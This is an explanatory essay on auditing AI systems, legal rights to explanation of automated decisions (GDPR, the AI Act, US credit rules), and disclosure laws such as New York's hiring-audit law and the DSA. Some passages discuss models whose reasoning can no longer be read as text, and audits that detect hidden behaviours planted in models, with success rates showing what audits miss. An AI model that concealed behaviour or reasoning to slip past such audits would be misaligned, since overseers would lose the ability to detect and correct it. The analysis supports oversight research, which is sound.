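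Future models may put even less of their reasoning into text. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which can pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word, so more of the computation can happen without producing any text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

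### What an auditor can claim

Partial understanding is enough for some claims. If an auditor changes one thing about the input and the output changes reliably, the auditor can say what caused the change in the cases tested. The finding about Gemma's parameter names is an example, and it is true whether or not anyone understands how the network processes names. The auditor would need further tests to know whether the same thing happens in a different program.

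It is often easier to show that an explanation is false than to show that it is true. If a lender says that income played no part in a refusal, the auditor can change the income, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the score changes, the lender's statement is false, but an unchanged score supports the statement only for the incomes the auditor tried.

Evidence from activations is mostly useful for deciding what to test next. In *AuditBench*, a feature about regulation led the agent to ask the model about regulation, and the model's answers confirmed the behaviour. An auditor who reports only the feature is relying on a label that another language model may have written. The evidence is much stronger if the auditor can also suppress the feature and show that the behaviour stops.

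The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one in ten of the models that an auditor examines has one, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. With the most successful tool in *AuditBench*, which found 58% of the behaviours, the chance that a model with a clean result still has a hidden behaviour is:

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

The audit usefully cuts the risk from 10% to 4.5%, but at the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it would cut the risk only to about 8%. Both figures are generous because the agent could make ten guesses for each model, and an auditor who made ten accusations against a company to get one right would soon lose credibility.

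Auditors could at least help regulators interpret an audit that finds no problems by publishing how often their methods find behaviours planted in similar models. Medical laboratories similarly report how often a test detects a disease. For a new model, however, nobody yet knows which planted behaviours are similar enough to the real ones for those rates to apply.

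## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

When a bank turns someone down, she can't rerun its model with different inputs, so she has to rely on the explanation she gets. Even a true explanation helps only if she can do something with it. People use explanations to contest a decision, to supervise a system that advises them, or to decide whether to trust it. European law mostly addresses contesting decisions, while most experiments study supervision and trust.

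### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

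Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the introductory text, which isn't binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people could demand only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information isn't meaningful unless it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. In practice, they disagreed about whether a bank, for example, has to tell a particular applicant why it refused them.

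### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit scores to German businesses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. If the Court had accepted this, she would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

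The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The ruling is less clear about cases where a bank considers the score alongside other evidence, or where the consequences are milder. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) summarises a pending Austrian case in which a consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically withholds options such as "buy now, pay later" from customers with poor credit ratings.

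In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

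An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive:

- the personal data that the company had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value; and
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the rest.

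The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", which largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles for solely automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its model is too complicated.

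The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to the customer, the company has to explain the difference. But the Court did not say that she must receive enough information to test the explanation herself, which the expert had wanted.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly remedies the problem. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

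This is a version of Pasquale's qualified transparency, and it lets somebody with inside access check what the company says. It is also slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, and more than five years later the customer was still trying to enforce that ruling.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people an explicit right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else.

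Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person makes the final choice. If a manager rejects a job applicant after reading an AI system's assessment, the decision may not be "solely" automated under the GDPR, but the applicant could still ask how the assessment contributed. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much the new right adds to the GDPR but argues that it can still be useful.

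The EU has delayed most of the surrounding rules. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 moved the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the same date for credit assessments of individuals.

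It isn't clear whether this also delays Article 86. The amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

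Older systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a grace period for types of system already on the market before the new date. The grace period lasts until someone significantly changes the system's design. If it covers Article 86, a lender would have a reason to keep an old scoring model.

Two cases about Article 86 have already reached the Court of Justice. In one, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a Bulgarian telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and he wants to know how its software calculated them. One question in the other case, reproduced by EU Law Radar, is whether it is enough that an expert has verified an algorithm's result. If so, a person could receive an assurance that the result was checked instead of the reasons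 for it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can succeed under Article 86 yet.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main federation of consumer organisations, warns that the right to explanation could become a formality without guidelines. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse one. It also thinks an explanation should help people recognise violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. That would be hard to do with an explanation of one decision, because it doesn't show how the model treats other people.

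### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the European argument about what "solely automated" means doesn't arise.

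The notices are short, however. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60:

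| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 62 |

Her largest shortfall is 10 points on income when she is compared with people who just passed, and 12 points on credit history when she is compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, but she would act differently depending on which one she received. She couldn't learn from either one how many points she needs or how to get them.

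### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people this information instead of describing the model's internal logic. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time.

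To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired result y′. It minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between the two applicants, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on reaching the desired result.

Suppose a lender calculates a score in this way and requires at least 20:

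score = income in thousands of euros − 2 × debt in thousands of euros − 6 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode

An applicant from that postcode earns €36,000 and owes €8,000, so she scores 36 − 16 − 6 = 14. The lender could truthfully tell her any of these things:

- She would have got the loan if she had earned €6,000 more.
- She would have got the loan if she had owed €3,000 less.
- She would have got the loan if she had lived somewhere else.

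Whether the income change or the debt change counts as smaller depends on how the lender measures distance. In euros, the debt change is smaller. Wachter and her co-authors instead divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and debts by €2,000, the income change is 0.6 times the typical variation and the debt change is 1.5 times, so the income change is smaller.

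If the applicant planned to apply again, she would probably want the debt counterfactual, because she can pay off a debt. If she wanted to contest the decision, she would want to know about the postcode, because its use might be a sign of unlawful discrimination. A lender that mentioned only her income would be truthful but would leave out the fact she most needed. Wachter and her co-authors recognise that one decision can have several counterfactuals and suggest giving people more than one.

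Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan make a related criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). A person may be unable to change one of a model's inputs without changing something else about her life. Someone who changes jobs to earn €6,000 more will have spent less time in her current job, which another model might count against her. The lender may also replace its model before she reapplies, and the counterfactual explanation doesn't oblige it to approve her.

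In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice said that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent if it told a person how much the result would have changed had her data been different. This makes such counterfactual explanations an attractive way for companies to comply. Courts should ask who chose the counterfactual and whether the person can also see the factors she might have grounds to challenge.

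### How often people contest a decision and win

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires companies to publish how many people ask for explanations, or how many then get a decision reversed. Nobody can therefore calculate a reliable success rate for either law.

For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues recruited insurance customers to ask 26 companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. Many replies were incomplete or had other shortcomings. The researchers also found that the translations of "meaningful information" could lead to different interpretations. The Court of Justice later addressed this problem by treating the various meanings as complementary. Companies may give better answers now that the court has ruled.

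American credit reports provide better figures on what happens when people can check the data behind a decision. In a Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with researchers' help. About 26% identified at least one potentially important error, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute had a report changed in some way. About 5% of all participants had errors serious enough that they might have had to pay more for credit.

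These people had expert help and had volunteered to look for errors, so the study is probably better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens after a refusal. It also concerns wrong data, which are much easier to challenge than a wrong model. An applicant can prove that she repaid a loan, but she can't easily prove that a model gives late payments too much weight.

Whether a challenge succeeds also depends on the person who hears it. Under the GDPR, someone who contests an automated decision can ask for human intervention, and the employee who reviews the decision may see the same score and explanation as the applicant. How useful the review is then depends on whether the explanation helps the employee notice when the model is wrong.

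### Supervising a system

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people supervise a model better when it is readable. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people could see either how it calculated its estimate or only the estimate itself.

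People who could see the simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was sensible. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing how odd these apartments were. This weakens the case for giving readable models to employees who make quick decisions, although an expert who studies a model at length, like the doctors in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia example, may still find its errors.

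In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues gave 1,626 people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. People with AI advice sometimes did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

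An invented example shows why this matters for oversight. A system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, an employee accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so she decides 82 cases correctly (72 accepted + 10 rejected). With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so she decides 83 correctly (76 + 7). Her accuracy rises slightly, but she catches seven of the system's 20 errors instead of ten. A company that measured only her accuracy would conclude that explanations had improved supervision.

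In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something.

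These averages suggest that adding an explanation won't make an employee an effective check on a model that is usually more accurate than she is. They don't show that human review is pointless, because most of the experiments measured performance on short tasks, and a reviewer of a loan decision may learn facts from the applicant that the model wasn't given.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's route much quicker than finding one. Credit scores rarely come with explanations that help in this way, because nobody can tell from the explanation whether the applicant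 would have repaid.

Experiments with language models have produced similar results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages retrieved by a search. People worked faster with the explanations and were similarly accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but did not work better than showing them the retrieved passages.

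In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied 308 people answering difficult questions with help from a language model, and found the same pattern as Bansal. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch.

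### Trusting a system

Companies often say that explanations build trust, but an explanation can do this without giving people good reason to trust the system. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested this in *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), using a model that advised on bail and relied on race and gender. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the model when its explanation mentioned factors that correlate with race and gender instead of race and gender themselves. The misleading explanation still matched most of the model's decisions, so checking it against those decisions wouldn't easily have exposed it.

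People can also mistake length for accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues had people read a language model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the extra length didn't make the answers better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model gave its answer a low probability, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

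## Whether disclosure duties change what companies do

A public disclosure is available to everyone, so it can work even if only a few people act on it, whereas an explanation usually reaches one person, who may be able to do little with it. In a shortened version of the cycle that Fung, Graham and Weil describe, disclosure works only if a company publishes the information, the information is accurate, somebody uses it, and the company responds. With AI systems, companies have often either not published the information or published information that was inaccurate.

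### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

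For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers may not mean mass evasion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the survey said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

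Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could be used as evidence. Of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But they cite *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The published results are therefore probably better than typical.

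Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because the reports Wright and colleagues analysed contained about 30 ratios each.

The published figures are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio for women could be from 0.67 (if the tool rejected them all) to 1.0 (if it selected them all). Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the rest, the figure was 28%. Some auditors used invented applicants, and at least one gave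 them randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

The law depends on job seekers reading the audits and avoiding biased tools. The students often couldn't find an audit in 30 minutes, and none of the reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. The city agency that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of how well this worked. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

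The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency may change course, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as having more money and staff, and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities.

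The law changed how some employers hire. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants may be better off without a biased tool, but the people who replace it may also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish audits of human hiring decisions.

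Nobody knows whether the tools that employers kept have become fairer. Employers and auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one when they posted it, and Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Two states have since passed laws that require employers to notify people about AI tools but not to audit the tools, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027. Illinois's law has applied since January 2026 and also prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. This prohibition addresses the biggest weakness of Local Law 144, but without audits a rejected applicant may struggle to prove that a tool discriminates.

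### Three ways a disclosure law can fail

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws that require developers to disclose information about their training data, and New York's hiring law has all three.

The specification gap is the difference between the information a law requires and the information needed to achieve its purpose. Shen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of disclosure about training data: a written description, a way to check whether a particular document is included, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. California's AB 2013 requires only a description, so a person can't learn from it whether the developer used her work. Similarly, Local Law 144 lets an employer post a hiring tool audit that relies mostly on data from other companies' applicants, which may reveal little about how the employer's own use of the tool affects people.

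The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether a disclosure is true. Regulators can't verify some statements about training data by testing the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned. They may have to rely on complaints from people who know the facts, and New York's experience suggests that few will come.

The impact gap, which Shen and colleagues also call the outcome gap, remains even if the information is relevant and true. A developer can publish an accurate description of its data and keep using the same data, and an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the same tool.

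### Instagram's reports

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports on the content they remove. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, checked whether the numbers in Instagram's first four reports were consistent. In the first, Instagram gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the listed categories added up to 4.9 million. By the fourth, the gap had shrunk to fewer than 150,000 removals out of 6.8 million.

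Uncategorised spam may explain most of the original gap. Instagram labelled the total as including "other violations", and the first report had no category for spam, which accounted for 29.6 million removals in the second. Still, the first report did not break down 94% of the removals. Sekwenz and colleagues also found major discrepancies between two of the reports and a public database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions.

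The reports became more consistent, but they provide little evidence about whether moderation improved. Spam removals could drop because Instagram's users posted less spam, because Instagram missed more of it, or because Instagram counted it differently. The fourth report also merged some categories, so readers can no longer track removals for drug sales and gun sales separately. An auditor would need a sample of posts, including some that Instagram left up, to tell whether it was making better decisions.

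### What AI developers disclose

Since 2023, when few laws required disclosure, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI developers disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item of information it discloses about things such as training data, computing power and how people use the model.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Range |
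|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 to 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 14 to 95 |

For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and many disclosed facts they had not published before. This suggests that a public ranking and a direct request can increase disclosure without a law. But the gains didn't last, and the average score fell in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers assessed a different set of companies in 2025 and changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95 that year, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with a high score could still build an unsafe model.

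California's SB 53 has made some disclosures compulsory since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report when they release a new model; and
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

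The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Several large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the most important change is probably that breaking one is now illegal. But companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

A framework may be hard to enforce because a regulator may first have to decide what the company meant by it. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

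It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made models safer. California receives the incident reports confidentially and is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose similar duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law on AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

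### Restaurant hygiene grades

Supporters of disclosure often cite the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998, which even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept as a success. The evidence comes mainly from Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), which found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Restaurants that had to display an A earned about 5.7% more than before, while those with a C earned about 1% less. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

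The last finding has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data and found a similar drop in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The region had its largest recorded salmonella outbreak shortly before Los Angeles adopted the grades, so cases would have fallen anyway.

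The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because inspectors may score more generously when a restaurant's income depends on the grade. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego got an A, and that in New York City a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection.

Grades therefore probably influence where people eat, but it is much less certain that they prevent illness. Customers can use a grade only because a government inspector visits the kitchen and reduces the findings to one letter. Local Law 144 provides for neither government inspections nor a single grade, and even where both exist, as with restaurants, disclosure may raise grades more than it improves hygiene.

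### Naming companies in an audit

A better example of changed conduct involved no disclosure duty. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They published the error rates of three named companies. The software was nearly always right about men with lighter skin but often wrong about women with darker skin.

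Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
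| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison suggests that naming the three companies made a difference. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew about the photographs by the second test and could have adjusted their software to do well on similar ones. But such a large improvement within months is hard to explain as a coincidence.

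Success was more likely because the researchers could test the software themselves, without relying on the companies for accurate figures. Anyone could also understand the result, and developers knew how to reduce the errors, for instance by training on more varied faces. A platform accused of distorting an election may have no similarly quick remedy. Reducing the errors also didn't resolve whether companies should sell face analysis to the police or employers at all.

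### What the DSA has made platforms do

The DSA combines disclosure with enforcement, since the European Commission can investigate very large platforms and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. By December 2026 its main results were:

| Company | Fines and binding commitments | Preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined €120 million in December 2025 | Led to the fine |
| Temu | Fined in May 2026 over its risk assessment | Further findings on unsafe products |
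| AliExpress | Fined, after earlier commitments on tracing sellers and detecting illegal products | Led to the fine |
| TikTok | Commitments on a rewards programme and its advertisement archive | Researchers' access (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026), its feed (November 2026) |
| Meta | Commitments on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation (November 2026) | Researchers' access (October 2025), addictive design (July 2026) |

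Neither a preliminary finding nor a fine changes a product by itself. The clearest changes came from commitments.

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment that the DSA requires. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and later made a binding promise not to bring them back. The duty to assess risks did not stop the launch, but it gave the Commission grounds to act quickly.

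The European Commission had objected that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not give users a simple way to report illegal posts, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Reporting one took 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta has agreed to cut this to two. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, published on 30 November 2026.

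### Company disclosures or the Commission's inquiries?

Company disclosures helped start several of these cases. When the Commission opened its investigations of X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta in 2023 and 2024, it cited both the risk assessment each company had submitted and the companies' answers to its questions, so it is unclear which mattered more.

The Temu case shows how disclosure and outside testing can work together. Temu based its risk assessment largely on general information about the industry. The Commission bought products from the site and found that shoppers were very likely to come across ones that broke EU rules, including baby toys. These purchases gave the Commission most of its evidence that the risk assessment was wrong. The assessment let it show that Temu had failed to examine the problem, which the purchases alone could not have proved.

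The addictive design cases concern features that anyone can see, such as endless scrolling, and companies' alleged failure to examine them. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects that Meta did not adequately assess the risks to users' physical and mental well-being. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* describes a similar finding against TikTok. The duty to write a risk assessment lets the Commission criticise a company's assessment even if it never mentions the problem.

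Disclosure was hardly necessary to detect other violations. Anyone with an Instagram account could have counted the clicks, and researchers knew that X was rejecting their applications because they received the rejections. In these cases the Commission mainly contributed the power to impose a fine. Some platforms may also have fixed problems before they had to report them, but those fixes would not appear in the public record.

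Disclosure may prove more useful for checking whether the remedies work. In its fourth DSA report, Instagram reported receiving about 164,000 notices of illegal content and removing content in about 39,000 cases. That is very few notices for a service with 272 million monthly users in the EU, though many people probably use Instagram's ordinary reporting tools instead. If the two-click process makes reporting easier, the number of notices per month should rise. If the share that leads to a removal falls sharply at the same time, many of the new notices are probably unfounded. Outsiders could check this with figures Meta already has to publish, as long as Meta counts notices and removals the same way before and after the change.

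## Who checks the auditors

A regulator that relies on auditors has to know whether they are honest. It can appoint someone to check them, but that person may also be careless or corrupt, and so may whoever checks that person. If every overseer needs another overseer, no audit can be trusted.

### Juvenal's question and Hurwicz's answer

The line usually quoted on this question, "Sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("But who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes from the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth satire. Juvenal was mocking husbands who set guards over their wives to keep them faithful, not writing about government. In the next line, he says that a clever wife starts with the guards.

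The economist Leonid Hurwicz made the question the title of his Nobel lecture. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, distinguishes the moves that the rules of a game allow from everything the players could actually do, including cheating. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than obeying. A guard therefore doesn't have to be virtuous, as long as dishonesty would cost him more than it pays. Hurwicz describes several ways the chain of guards can end:

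- **Voters.** If the police are corrupt and their supervisors tolerate it, citizens can vote the supervisors out. The citizens have a reason to do so because they are the people the police should protect.
- **Ambition.** In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials ran a sting operation against them, which also helped the officials' own careers.
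- **Principle.** Some people refuse to behave corruptly and have enough power to discourage others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real.
- **A circle.** Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

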